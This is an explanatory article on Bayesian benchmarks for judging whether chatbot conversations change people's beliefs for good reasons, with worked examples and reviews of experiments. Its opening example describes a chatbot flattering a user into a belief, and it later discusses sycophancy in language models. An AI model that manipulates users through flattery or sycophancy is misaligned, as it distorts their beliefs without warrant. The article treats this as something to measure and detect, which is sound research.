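# Bayesian Benchmarks for Judging How Conversations with AI Change Beliefs

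## Bayes' rule and the measurement of belief change

A Bayesian benchmark for belief change uses Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, to calculate how far evidence should move a person's opinion, given their starting opinion. Researchers can then compare the result with how far the person's opinion actually moved. Economists and psychologists have long compared people's judgments with Bayes' rule in the laboratory, but applying it to conversations with AI is a newer proposal. The reason for trying is that chatbots change people's minds, and researchers can tell little from the size of a change about whether the person had good grounds for it.

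Suppose two people each think there is a 30% chance that a supplement improves sleep. After each talks to a chatbot for ten minutes, both put the chance at 46%. The chatbot told the first person about a sound trial of the supplement, but mostly told the second that they ask unusually perceptive questions and that people with their instincts tend to be right about such things. The before-and-after score is 16 points in both cases.

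Most experiments on AI persuasion rely on scores of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, studies generally measure how far people say they agree with a statement before and after they see AI-generated text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who rated their belief about a question of policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked with a model that argued for one side, others read information cards, and all rated their belief again. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, were studying manipulation but called their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because, as they explain in a footnote, a participant who changed their mind may have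 met both persuasive and manipulative cues.

### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion works by giving the person relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. El-Sayed, Akbulut, McCroskery and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice because many exchanges contain some of each.

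Bengio and colleagues define manipulation slightly differently, as influencing someone without that person's full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise describes manipulation as often covert. But a definition based on awareness handles some cases badly, such as when a person notices that a chatbot is flattering them and still warms to its conclusion. Philosophers also dispute whether bypassing reasoning is the right test for manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people often take a credible source's testimony at face value without being manipulated.

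These definitions all concern how influence works, which an experimenter cannot observe directly. One alternative is to specify what a legitimate change of mind would have looked like and compare the observed change with it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier polls, while a control group discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts in opinion after the policy conversations correlated with the shifts in the polls. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the researchers found no such narrowing after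 the AI conversations.

That standard applies to average opinion, on questions somebody has already polled. A Bayesian benchmark applies to one person at a time, and it needs a claim that is either true or false, such as "the supplement improves sleep." "The government should fund the supplement" is arguably not such a claim.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability a person gives a claim before the conversation is the prior, and the probability they give it afterwards is the posterior. A piece of evidence has two likelihoods, the probability of seeing it if the claim is true and the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In the sleep trial, these are the chance of such a result if the supplement works and the chance of the same result if it doesn't. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 1 means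 the evidence has no bearing on the claim, and a ratio below 1 means the evidence counts against it.

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that the evidence affects the result of this formula only through the likelihood ratio. The person's earlier beliefs enter through the prior. Researchers can therefore measure the likelihood ratio and the prior separately, as the benchmark requires.

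Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that strength of evidence is easier to think about on the log-odds scale. When a chatbot offers several pieces of evidence, their log likelihood ratios add up if the pieces are independent of one another both when the claim is true and when it is false. (Two news stories about the same trial are close to being one piece of evidence.) All log odds below use natural logarithms.

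Percentage points are a poor substitute for log odds in measuring belief change. A move from 50% to 59% and a move from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the first requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and the second requires a ratio of 11. Evidence with a ratio of 2 should take a person from 5% to just under 10%, or from 50% to 67%, so two people can respond perfectly to the same argument and show quite different changes in percentage points. Log odds are awkward at probabilities of 0 and 1, where they are infinite, so no finite amount of evidence should move a person who starts out certain.

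The case for treating Bayes' rule as a standard for how people ought to think is partly arithmetic. If a person's probabilities for a claim and for some evidence fit together, they already fix the probability of the claim given that evidence. Conditionalization is the further norm that a person who learns that evidence and nothing else should adopt this conditional probability as their new opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* counts conditionalization as one of the two core norms of the Bayesian approach and reviews the main arguments for it. According to the Dutch book argument, a bookmaker can offer someone who plans to update in any other way a series of bets that are each acceptable to that person when offered but together lose money whatever happens. According to the standard accuracy argument, which Briggs and Pettigrew describe in *An Accuracy-Dominance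 Argument for Conditionalization*, a person who wants beliefs close to the truth should expect, before the evidence arrives, to do better by conditionalizing.

Both arguments have critics. One objection to Dutch book arguments is that the risk of losing money is a practical reason to change one's beliefs, not an epistemic one. It matters more here that neither argument identifies a correct prior. The benchmark takes the person's starting opinion as given, however odd, and applies only to how that opinion should change.

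### A worked example

Suppose a participant gives a prior of 0.30 to the claim that the supplement works. The chatbot then describes a trial with a favourable result. Such a result has a probability of 0.6 if the supplement works and 0.3 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2.

The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives posterior odds of about 0.86, which convert to a probability of 0.86/1.86, or about 0.46. This is the warranted posterior, which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the stated prior and likelihoods. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 supplements like this one, 300 work, and 180 of those produce a favourable trial. The other 700 don't work, but 210 of them also produce a favourable trial. Of the 390 supplements with a favourable trial, 180 work, or 46%.

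The participant, however, reports 0.70. Her odds have risen from 0.43 to 2.33, a factor of about 5.4. This factor is her implied likelihood ratio, the strength of evidence that would make her change of mind correct. *Odds technical explanation*, an online tutorial, does the same calculation for someone whose probability goes from 1/3 to 4/5. The odds rise from 1:2 to 4:1, so if the person reasoned correctly, they must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8.

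In log odds, the participant moved from −0.85 to +0.85, a change of about 1.69, when the evidence warranted a change of 0.69. The excess of about 1.0 means she responded as if the trial's likelihood ratio were about 2.7 times its actual value.

The measured excess does not show what caused it. Flattery or a misreading of the trial could have produced it. Or the chatbot may have made a second, independent argument, with a ratio of 2.7, that the researcher overlooked. In that case, the benchmark was wrong because the right answer was 0.70.

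Other reports from the same starting point, with the same evidence, come out as follows.

| Reported posterior | Implied likelihood ratio | Change in log odds minus warranted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.4 | +1.0 | Over-updating |
| 0.46 | 2.0 | 0 | Matches the benchmark |
| 0.38 | 1.4 | −0.3 | Under-updating |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.7 | Under-updating (no movement) |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | −1.2 | Wrong direction |

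Over-updating is moving past the warranted posterior, and under-updating is stopping short of it. *The Perils of Overreaction* (Von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) gives equivalent definitions. A person overreacts if the Bayesian posterior lies between their prior and their own posterior, and underreacts if their own posterior lies between their prior and the Bayesian one. The participant who heard about a favourable trial and dropped to 0.20 fits neither definition. Her gap is negative, like an under-updater's, but she treated evidence for the claim as evidence against it. Researchers need to count movement in the wrong direction separately, because grouping it with under-updating would hide this difference. When the evidence is against the claim, all the signs in the table reverse. When the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, any movement is over-updating because the warranted posterior equals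 the prior.

How much harm an updating error can do depends on its direction. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer imagine an adversary who knows how a person updates and can offer that person any choice of gambles. If the person overreacts, the adversary can make their expected loss as large as he likes. For example, the participant at 0.70 will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the supplement works, since she values it at $70. At the warranted posterior the ticket is worth only about $46, and the adversary can multiply the stakes. Had the trial gone the other way, she would have updated correctly to about 0.20 and refused the ticket, so she would have no gain there to offset the loss.

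Someone who always underreacts is safe from this adversary. Any gamble that leaves them worse off after one result leaves them better off by at least as much after another. This seems a decent reason to worry more about over-updating than under-updating, though the model is much simpler than a conversation. The adversary in the model has no control over what evidence the person sees, but a chatbot usually does.

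### The proposal as a procedure

Put together, the proposal has four steps:

1. Measure the prior, by asking the person for a probability before the conversation.
2. Establish the strength of the evidence that the conversation contained, as a likelihood ratio.
3. Compute the warranted posterior from the two.
4. Ask for the person's posterior and compare it with the warranted one, preferably in log odds.

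Suppose that, for the two people at the start, the trial had a likelihood ratio of 2 and the flattery a ratio of 1, since a chatbot built to please would give the same compliments whether or not the supplement worked. The first person's move from 30% to 46% then matches the benchmark. The benchmark for the second person is no change, so their entire movement of 0.69 is excess.

No published study appears to have carried out all four steps with people in open conversation with an AI. The nearest work concerns a narrower belief about how often an AI is right. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants saw on each trial whether an AI had answered correctly and reported their belief about its accuracy before and after. The researchers estimated how firmly each participant held their initial belief by asking what they would think after a single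 correct answer and after a single wrong one. This firmness determines how far the belief should move under Bayes' rule. A participant who starts at 70%, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on nine earlier observations, should rise to 73% after one success. The researchers then compared the observed changes with the Bayesian ones. In this comparison, a slope of 1 means correct updating, a lower slope means caution, and a higher slope means overreaction. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis with a benchmark of the same type, shows how much can depend on how firmness is measured. Where participants' answers did not give a usable estimate, the benchmark often fell back on a fixed value of 10 observations, and the researchers reran their analysis with 5 and with 20 to see whether the pattern held.

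In a study without a chatbot, Cao and colleagues (2019) asked people for their priors, likelihoods and posteriors, and compared the reported posteriors with those computed from the priors and likelihoods using Bayes' rule. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated the test on two language models and reports that people came close to the computed values.

*BASIL* (2025) also studies models and has no human participants. It uses a Bayesian standard to separate sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what the user already says, from a model's rational response to information. Sycophancy consistently increased the error in models that over-updated, but in models that under-updated it sometimes moved the answer closer to the correct posterior for the wrong reason.

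## Which posterior does the evidence warrant?

Computing a warranted posterior requires two likelihoods, and people can disagree about both. The likelihoods in the worked example, which gave a ratio of 2, were assumed. In a real study someone has to supply them, and the warranted posterior depends on whose likelihoods are used.

### The coherence benchmark and the outside benchmark

The researcher can ask the participant how probable she thinks a favourable trial would be if the supplement worked, and how probable if it didn't. Combining her answers with her prior gives the coherence benchmark, which shows whether her own opinions fit together. Cao and colleagues used a benchmark of this type. Combining her prior instead with likelihoods that the experimenter has fixed or that other people have judged gives the outside benchmark. *Bayesian or biased?*, a study of political beliefs, used an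 outside benchmark. It compared people's posteriors with those of an unbiased Bayesian and found that more analytic thinkers came closer.

The two benchmarks can disagree sharply. The participant who went from 0.30 to 0.70 had an implied likelihood ratio of 5.4. Suppose she thinks that 81% of supplements that work get a favourable trial, and 15% of those that don't. Her own likelihood ratio is then also 5.4, so she passes the coherence test exactly, but by the outside ratio of 2 she has over-updated by 1.0 in log odds. Even the person whom the chatbot flattered from 30% to 46% passes the coherence test if they sincerely hold the much stranger belief that a chatbot is twice as likely to praise their instincts when the supplement works.

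It is also possible to pass the outside test and fail the coherence test. Someone might give likelihoods with a ratio of 5.4 and then move only to 0.46. She has overrated the trial and then failed to follow her own rating, and the two errors cancel. A researcher who has both benchmarks can separate them:

gap from outside benchmark = (log own ratio − log outside ratio) + (log implied ratio − log own ratio)

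The first bracket measures how far the person misjudged the evidence, and the second how far they departed from their own judgement of it. The brackets are +1.0 and 0 for the participant at 0.70, and +1.0 and −1.0 for the one at 0.46.

*Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (Little, 2022) sorts biases by whether they come from a wrong prior, a wrong likelihood or a wrong way of combining the two. Of these errors, the coherence benchmark can reveal only a wrong way of combining them. The outside benchmark is also sensitive to a wrong likelihood, but neither benchmark reveals a wrong prior.

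### A person who distrusts every official source

Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain food additive is safe. A chatbot tells him that the national health agency has reviewed the additive and declared it safe. He distrusts every official source, and he says there is a 95% chance the agency would declare the additive safe whether or not it was. He stays at 20%, as he should, because his likelihood ratio is 1.

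Suppose a panel of toxicologists judges that the agency declares 90% of safe additives safe, and 15% of unsafe ones. The outside likelihood ratio is then 6, which takes a prior of 20% to a warranted posterior of 60%. By this benchmark, he has under-updated by 1.8 in log odds by staying at 20%. If he thought the agency was twice as likely to reassure the public about an unsafe additive as about a safe one, coherence would require him to fall to 11%, even though that is the wrong direction by the outside benchmark.

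The benchmarks measure different things about him. He reasoned from what he already believed, so it would be odd to say that the conversation bypassed his reasoning. But he didn't give the agency's statement the weight it deserves, assuming the toxicologists are right about the agency. That assumption matters because some distrust of official bodies is deserved. An outside benchmark is only as good as its likelihoods, which are hard to measure for open conversations.

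His distrust works much like a second prior. He had it before the conversation began, and the coherence benchmark takes it as given, whatever its source. If an earlier conversation with a chatbot had manipulated him into distrusting the agency, a coherence test of this conversation would show nothing wrong.

### Why a prior and a posterior are not enough

It would be convenient to skip the likelihoods and find the error from the two reported beliefs alone. That is impossible in nearly every case, and the proof is short. Let p be the prior and q the posterior, both strictly between 0 and 1. The implied likelihood ratio is

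K = [q/(1−q)] ÷ [p/(1−p)]

which is always a positive, finite number. If K is at least 1, let the evidence have a probability of 1 if the claim is true and 1/K if it is false. If K is less than 1, let the probabilities be K and 1. Either way these are legitimate likelihoods with a ratio of K. Bayes' rule then gives posterior odds of K × p/(1−p), which equal q/(1−q), so the warranted posterior is q. Some pair of likelihoods therefore makes any such change of mind exactly correct. In fact infinitely many pairs do, since halving both likelihoods leaves their ratio alone.

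This covers every row of the earlier table, including the participant who heard about a favourable trial and dropped from 0.30 to 0.20. Her implied likelihood ratio is 0.58, so her update would follow Bayes' rule if, for example, she thought a favourable trial had a probability of 0.35 when a supplement works and 0.60 when it doesn't. She might think so if she believed that sellers of ineffective supplements pay for more misleading research. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that a researcher who knows someone's prior and posterior still cannot tell whether that person followed Bayes' rule without knowing the true likelihoods.

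The same gap can hide wishful thinking. In one standard model, a person multiplies the probability of each possibility by a factor that grows with how pleasant they find it, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Little points out that this formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with pleasantness in place of the likelihood. A participant who badly wants the supplement to work can therefore reach the same posterior as an impartial participant who heard a second argument with a likelihood ratio of 2.7.

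Data on many people's posteriors add only a little to what one person's posterior shows. A signal structure is the process that determines which evidence a person sees when the claim is true and when it is false. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a proof that any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior can come from some signal structure. Suppose everyone starts at 1/3, and afterwards two thirds are at 1/2 and the rest at 0. Bayesians would show exactly this pattern if a message always appeared when the claim was true and appeared half the time when it was false.

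The exception concerns people who start out certain. If the prior is 0, Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of the evidence under the claim by 0, and the posterior is 0 whatever that likelihood is. A prior of 1 stays at 1 for the same reason. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025), which asks what Bayesian rationality rules out when the analyst assumes nothing about the signal structure, likewise notes that a possibility with zero probability must keep it. So anyone who moves away from 0 or 1 has broken Bayes' rule under every pair of likelihoods for which the rule gives an answer. (It gives none if the person sees something they had considered impossible, because the formula then becomes 0 divided by 0.)

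The exception is less useful in practice because someone who sets a slider to 0 may mean 0.4%. Moving from 0.4% to 30% requires a likelihood ratio of about 107, which is implausible for most conversations but doesn't violate the laws of probability.

### An experiment with AI recommendations

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, faced this problem in an experiment on advice from an AI. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, another term for the signal structure. Their 377 participants, all US residents, each looked at 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21 when the picture was taken. After each answer, an "AI Assistant" announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could change their answer. Accurate probabilities improved their chance of a $6 bonus, and the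 first and second answers were equally likely to count. The researchers dropped 68 rounds in which time ran out, leaving 60,252 pairs of prior and posterior beliefs.

Of the participants, 189 learned nothing about the AI's accuracy. The other 188 learned that it was right about 76% of the time and correctly classified about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. These rates seem to be what an outside benchmark requires. They give the "Over 21" recommendation a likelihood ratio of about 2.75 and the "Under 21" recommendation a ratio of 0.25.

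The researchers found that people in both groups hardly changed their beliefs when the AI confirmed an extreme prior, changed them a lot when it contradicted an extreme prior, and changed them much less when it contradicted a prior nearer the middle. The table compares their average responses with the posteriors that the two likelihood ratios would warrant. The middle rows are approximate because they use the midpoint of a ten-point range as the prior.

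| Average prior | Recommendation | Average posterior | Posterior warranted by the accuracy rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Over 21 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| About 0.45 | Over 21 | About 0.53 | 0.69 |
| About 0.55 | Under 21 | About 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.976 | Under 21 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

By this benchmark, people over-updated when the AI contradicted a strong opinion and under-updated when it contradicted a weak one. But Kovach and colleagues allow for other Bayesian benchmarks, because the accuracy rates are the right likelihoods only under an extra assumption.

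But the participant and the AI judged the same photograph. Suppose the face has a beard and the participant says 90%. If the AI also relies on beards, it might say "Over 21" for 95% of bearded people who are over 21 and for 85% of those who aren't. The likelihood ratio for this photograph is then 1.1, far below 2.75, because the recommendation mostly repeats what the participant has already seen. A Bayesian needs the AI's error rates for faces that look like this one, and nobody in the experiment had those. The overall rates are enough only if the AI's recommendation and the participant's impression are related solely through the person's true age. The researchers call this assumption signal-dependence neglect.

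Without the assumption, the identification problem returns. If the error rates can vary freely from one photograph to the next, a Bayesian could move from any prior strictly between 0 and 1 to any posterior in that range. Kovach and colleagues therefore say that there is no unique Bayesian benchmark when the signal structure is unknown, unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the structure the person perceives. The group that received no accuracy figures did not have even the overall error rates.

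They still think their data count against a Bayesian account, because a Bayesian with a prior of 0 or 1 never updates, while their participants often moved substantially from extreme priors. This argument is weaker for a reported prior of 2% than for a true 0. Their main likelihood-based model still fitted worse than its rivals when they treated reports at the ends of the scale as slightly less extreme. Assuming that people gradually learned how good the AI was doesn't help the Bayesian account either, because updating hardly changed over the 160 rounds.

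Participants' own estimates of the AI's accuracy also allow a rough coherence test. After the experiment, they estimated on average that the AI was right 67% or 68% of the time. If that figure applies to both recommendations, it implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2, which would raise a prior of 0.025 to about 0.05. Their average posterior was 0.32. This calculation again assumes signal-dependence neglect, so it is suggestive at best.

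The researchers then compared three models of what people were doing. The first, which they call quasi-Bayesian, keeps the structure of Bayes' rule but lets people give the wrong weight to each part:

log posterior odds = α + β₂ × log prior odds + β₁ × log likelihood ratio

Under Bayes' rule, α = 0 and both weights equal 1. The best fit had α = 0.14, with a weight of 0.78 on the prior and 0.51 on the recommendation.

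The other two models don't use likelihoods. Under the Contraction Rule, a person moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a belief that represents the recommendation. After "Over 21", the best fit was 30% of the way towards 0.85. Under weighted Inertial Updating, a person whose prior already agrees with the recommendation doesn't change their belief, and anyone else moves part of the way to 0.5. With the fitted fraction of 56%, someone at 0.10 who hears "Over 21" moves to about 0.32.

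The quasi-Bayesian model captured 42% of the predictable variation in people's posteriors, and each of the other two models captured about 91%. Unmodified Bayes' rule did worse, with a mean squared error on held-out data of about 0.055 using the overall accuracy rates and 0.053 using rates estimated separately for different priors, compared with 0.040 for the quasi-Bayesian model and 0.034 for the other two. Part of the explanation is that people left their answer unchanged 78.6% of the time, which inertial updating allows and a smooth formula doesn't. However, the researchers estimated that about a third of participants fitted the quasi-Bayesian model better than a version of inertial updating with personal thresholds.

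Telling people the AI's accuracy made little difference to any of this, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to create a clear benchmark by giving users a chatbot's track record. The experiment was also far simpler than a conversation, with two possible messages and known error rates for each. Nobody knows how often a chatbot would make a particular argument if a claim were true and how often if it were false.

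### Motivated reasoning or differing trust

Political scientists have a similar dispute over why Democrats and Republicans respond differently to evidence about climate change. A popular explanation is directional motivated reasoning, in which people reject evidence because they want to reach or keep a particular conclusion. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the findings are equally consistent with people wanting accurate beliefs but differing about which sources to trust.

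They describe a climate sceptic who reads a scientific report on human-caused warming and a news article about a climate hoax, then dismisses the report and accepts the article. If he is a motivated reasoner, he rates the report as weak because it contradicts his view. If he is trying to be accurate, he may rate it as weak because he already had little trust in scientists and more in the news outlet. He remains a sceptic in both cases, so his prior and posterior don't reveal whether his rating of the evidence depends on his belief about climate change or on other beliefs, such as his opinion of scientists.

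Holding the evidence constant doesn't settle which posterior it warrants. In one experiment that Druckman and McGrath discuss, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been protecting their view, or they may have had little trust in climate scientists. In another experiment, three of eight messages urging government action on climate change made Republicans less supportive of it. Even that response can be rational, because if a listener thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposing interests, the speaker's endorsement of a policy is evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio below 1.

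These points undermine the outside benchmark as a test of motive, because someone who rejects a source the researcher trusts may simply disagree about whether that source is reliable. The benchmark can still test for error, since people who sincerely want the truth can trust the wrong things. Druckman and McGrath cite a study in which a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory moved both liberals and conservatives away from the scientific consensus.

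Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, separated the two explanations by giving people evidence from which a Bayesian should infer nothing. One of his questions asked for the American murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each participant gave a median guess, a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message that the true answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to give the probability that it was True News.

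Suppose the message is "greater". True News sends it if the answer is above the participant's guess, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below. The participant gives each of these a probability of 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message should not change the participant's opinion of the source. The same holds for "less".

Participants nevertheless thought that messages favouring their own party's position were about 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it. Thaler found a clear difference on eight of the nine political topics. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The main results held when he repeated the experiment a year later with new participants.

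The design works because the participant's median and the rules of the game together fix the likelihoods, so the coherence benchmark and the outside benchmark coincide. It also rules out several ordinary errors as explanations for a gap in trust between the two messages. Someone who habitually gives new evidence too much or too little weight should still trust both messages equally, because that habit multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and here the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. So should a participant who mistakenly thinks that Fake News sends messages at random. A participant who took "Fake News" to mean outlets that slant against their party could show the gap and still be Bayesian, but only by disregarding the instructions.

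Experiments that supply the likelihoods are less realistic. Little and Nunnari point out that information in the world seldom comes with a known chance of being correct, and seldom tells people only that the truth lies above or below their guess. They propose a test that works with ordinary political arguments and requires no likelihoods. A Bayesian should reach the same final belief whatever order the same information arrives in. The order will matter if learning which side to favour changes how people process the arguments that follow.

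In the first study, participants learned which party's politicians supported a ballot proposition either before or after they read reasons for or against it. The order had no detectable effect. In the second study, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned which side they would argue only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Memory can also produce order effects, so the test isn't conclusive. Still, the contrast between the studies suggests that some apparent partisan bias reflects trust in one's own party, and that having to argue a case distorts how people take in evidence.

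### Limits on the stories that can excuse an update

One reply to the identification problem is that some of the likelihoods that would excuse a change of mind are not believable. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, develop this reply into a theory. They argue that an analyst who wants to explain away an apparent error should have to give a plausible account of why the person sees the evidence that way. The account they study is limited trust. Someone hears how a source is supposed to work, gives that description a probability of τ, and gives the remaining probability to a fixed alternative theory of where the evidence comes from:

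perceived likelihood = τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × alternative likelihood

The person then follows Bayes' rule with the perceived likelihoods.

Their example is a text message asking for money. A family member sends such a message with probability 2/3 if they are in need and 1/3 if they aren't. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so a recipient who is certain the message is genuine should double the odds that the sender is in need. But a scammer would ask for money whether or not the supposed sender needed it. If the recipient allows a 1% chance that the message is a scam, the ratio falls only to 1.97 for the family member but to 1.01 for the acquaintance. Starting from a 30% probability of need, the recipient should therefore raise it to 46% for the family member and leave it at about 30% for the acquaintance.

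Under full trust, then, making a message rarer without changing its likelihood ratio should have no effect, which can be tested. Noor and Yang prove that someone who violates this condition but satisfies their other conditions for Bayesian updating behaves exactly like a Bayesian with limited trust. A researcher who sees how that person responds to enough differently described sources can generally work out both the degree of trust and the alternative theory. Limited trust may be the norm. In an experiment Noor and Yang cite, 95% of participants acted as if they weren't completely confident in the signal structure.

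This gives a better test of the man who distrusts the health agency. Suppose he gives 5% probability to the toxicologists' description of the agency and 95% to the theory that it declares everything safe. If the agency declares something safe, his probability that it is safe then rises only from 20% to 21%. But an agency that declares everything safe would never issue a warning, so a warning would show that the toxicologists' description is right, and his probability should drop from 20% to 3%. If his alternative theory is instead that the agency's statements are no better than coin tosses, a warning should lower his probability only to 19%. Either response is coherent with the matching theory, but he is incoherent if he says the agency always declares things safe and then dismisses its warnings too.

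The same approach applies to over-updating. The participant who went from 0.30 to 0.70 might suspect that the chatbot knows more than it says and reports a favourable trial exactly when the supplement works. This suspicion would explain her posterior only if she gave it a probability of about 51%. In that case, an unfavourable report should lower her probability from 0.30 to 0.09, compared with 0.20 for someone who takes the trial at face value. If she hardly reacts to bad news, this explanation fails, and wishful thinking becomes more likely.

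Limited trust can also imitate confirmation bias. Someone who is confident of a claim finds contrary evidence surprising, and may take that as a sign that the source is unreliable. Noor and Yang show that this can reinforce people's existing opinions on average, even when everyone has the same alternative theory of the source. But a shared theory cannot explain the well-known finding that people on both sides of an issue become more convinced after seeing the same mixed evidence. That requires people with different priors to have different theories of the source, which brings the account close to the motivated reasoning it was supposed to replace.

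Noor and Yang acknowledge that a strategic source might change its behaviour when its supposed rules change, and that people may trust some descriptions of a source more than others. If both trust and the alternative theory can vary freely, nearly any response is Bayesian again. Someone also has to decide which alternative theories are plausible, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine that. A 51% chance that a chatbot mentions favourable trials only for supplements that work seems too high, but that is an outside judgement about the chatbot, the kind the coherence benchmark was meant to avoid.

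## Measuring beliefs before and after a conversation

The benchmark also needs each participant's probability from before and after the conversation, regardless of who supplies the likelihoods. Researchers usually ask participants to report these probabilities on a slider, and a misleading answer can look exactly like an error in reasoning.

### A claim that can be true and an answer that is a probability

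Suppose a participant rates her agreement with "The government should fund the supplement" at 60 out of 100 before a conversation and 70 after it. These ratings measure how much she favours the policy, not how probable she thinks anything is. Treating them as probabilities of 60% and 70% would give an implied likelihood ratio of 1.56, but that ratio would be meaningless because no observation would settle whether the claim is true.

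Agreement scores also lack a fixed unit. If 70 simply means more agreement than 60, a researcher could square every score and divide by 100 without losing information, since the answers would stay in the same order. Scores of 60 and 70 would become 36 and 49, and the implied likelihood ratio would rise to 1.71. Probabilities can't be rescaled this way, because someone who gives a claim a 70% chance should find a bet on it exactly as good as a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red.

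Even for a factual statement, a scale that measures agreement may not show how confident someone is. Someone who is certain that the supplement helps people fall asleep two minutes sooner might agree only mildly that it "improves sleep". It is better to ask for the probability of a claim that others could check, such as "Adults who take the supplement for a month fall asleep at least ten minutes sooner, on average, than adults who take a placebo." For a policy, the researcher can ask about the predictions behind people's support for it, such as whether funding the supplement would reduce sick leave by 5%. Some of the change in support may come from values rather than predictions, and the benchmark can't assess that part.

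Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends asking participants for the probability that one randomly chosen person did something, rather than for the percentage of people who did it. A belief about a percentage is a distribution over possible percentages, and a participant who has to give one number may report the distribution's average, midpoint or peak.

### Paying for honest answers

Participants may answer carelessly if they gain nothing from accuracy, so economists often pay for accurate answers. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the payment falls with the square of the error. For a reported probability q, the error is 1 − q if the claim is true and q if it is false. Honest reporting maximizes the average payment, but a cautious person may move their report towards 50% to make the two possible payments more equal.

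Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, removed this problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. After the participant reports q, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if the squared error is below it. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² if the claim is true and 1 − q² if it is false. For a participant whose real belief is p, the overall chance is

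p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. Attitudes to risk no longer matter, because anyone who wants the prize should want the highest chance of winning it. The table shows the chances of winning for someone who believes a claim is 80% likely.

| Report | Chance of winning if true | Chance of winning if false | Overall chance |
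|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The reward for honesty is small. Reporting 70% lowers this person's overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the claim is false. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that many people accept this tradeoff. They told students the exact probability that a randomly chosen urn was red, then asked them to report it. When students could see the chances of winning for each report, 41.5% of their reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% when they knew only that honesty gave them the best chance. Wrong reports also tended to err toward 50% when the chances were displayed.

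Reporting probabilities closer to 50% than one's actual beliefs could make a perfect Bayesian look cautious. Suppose someone correctly moves from 80% to 90%, which requires a likelihood ratio of 2.25, but reports moving from 70% to 80%. The reported probabilities imply a likelihood ratio of only 1.7.

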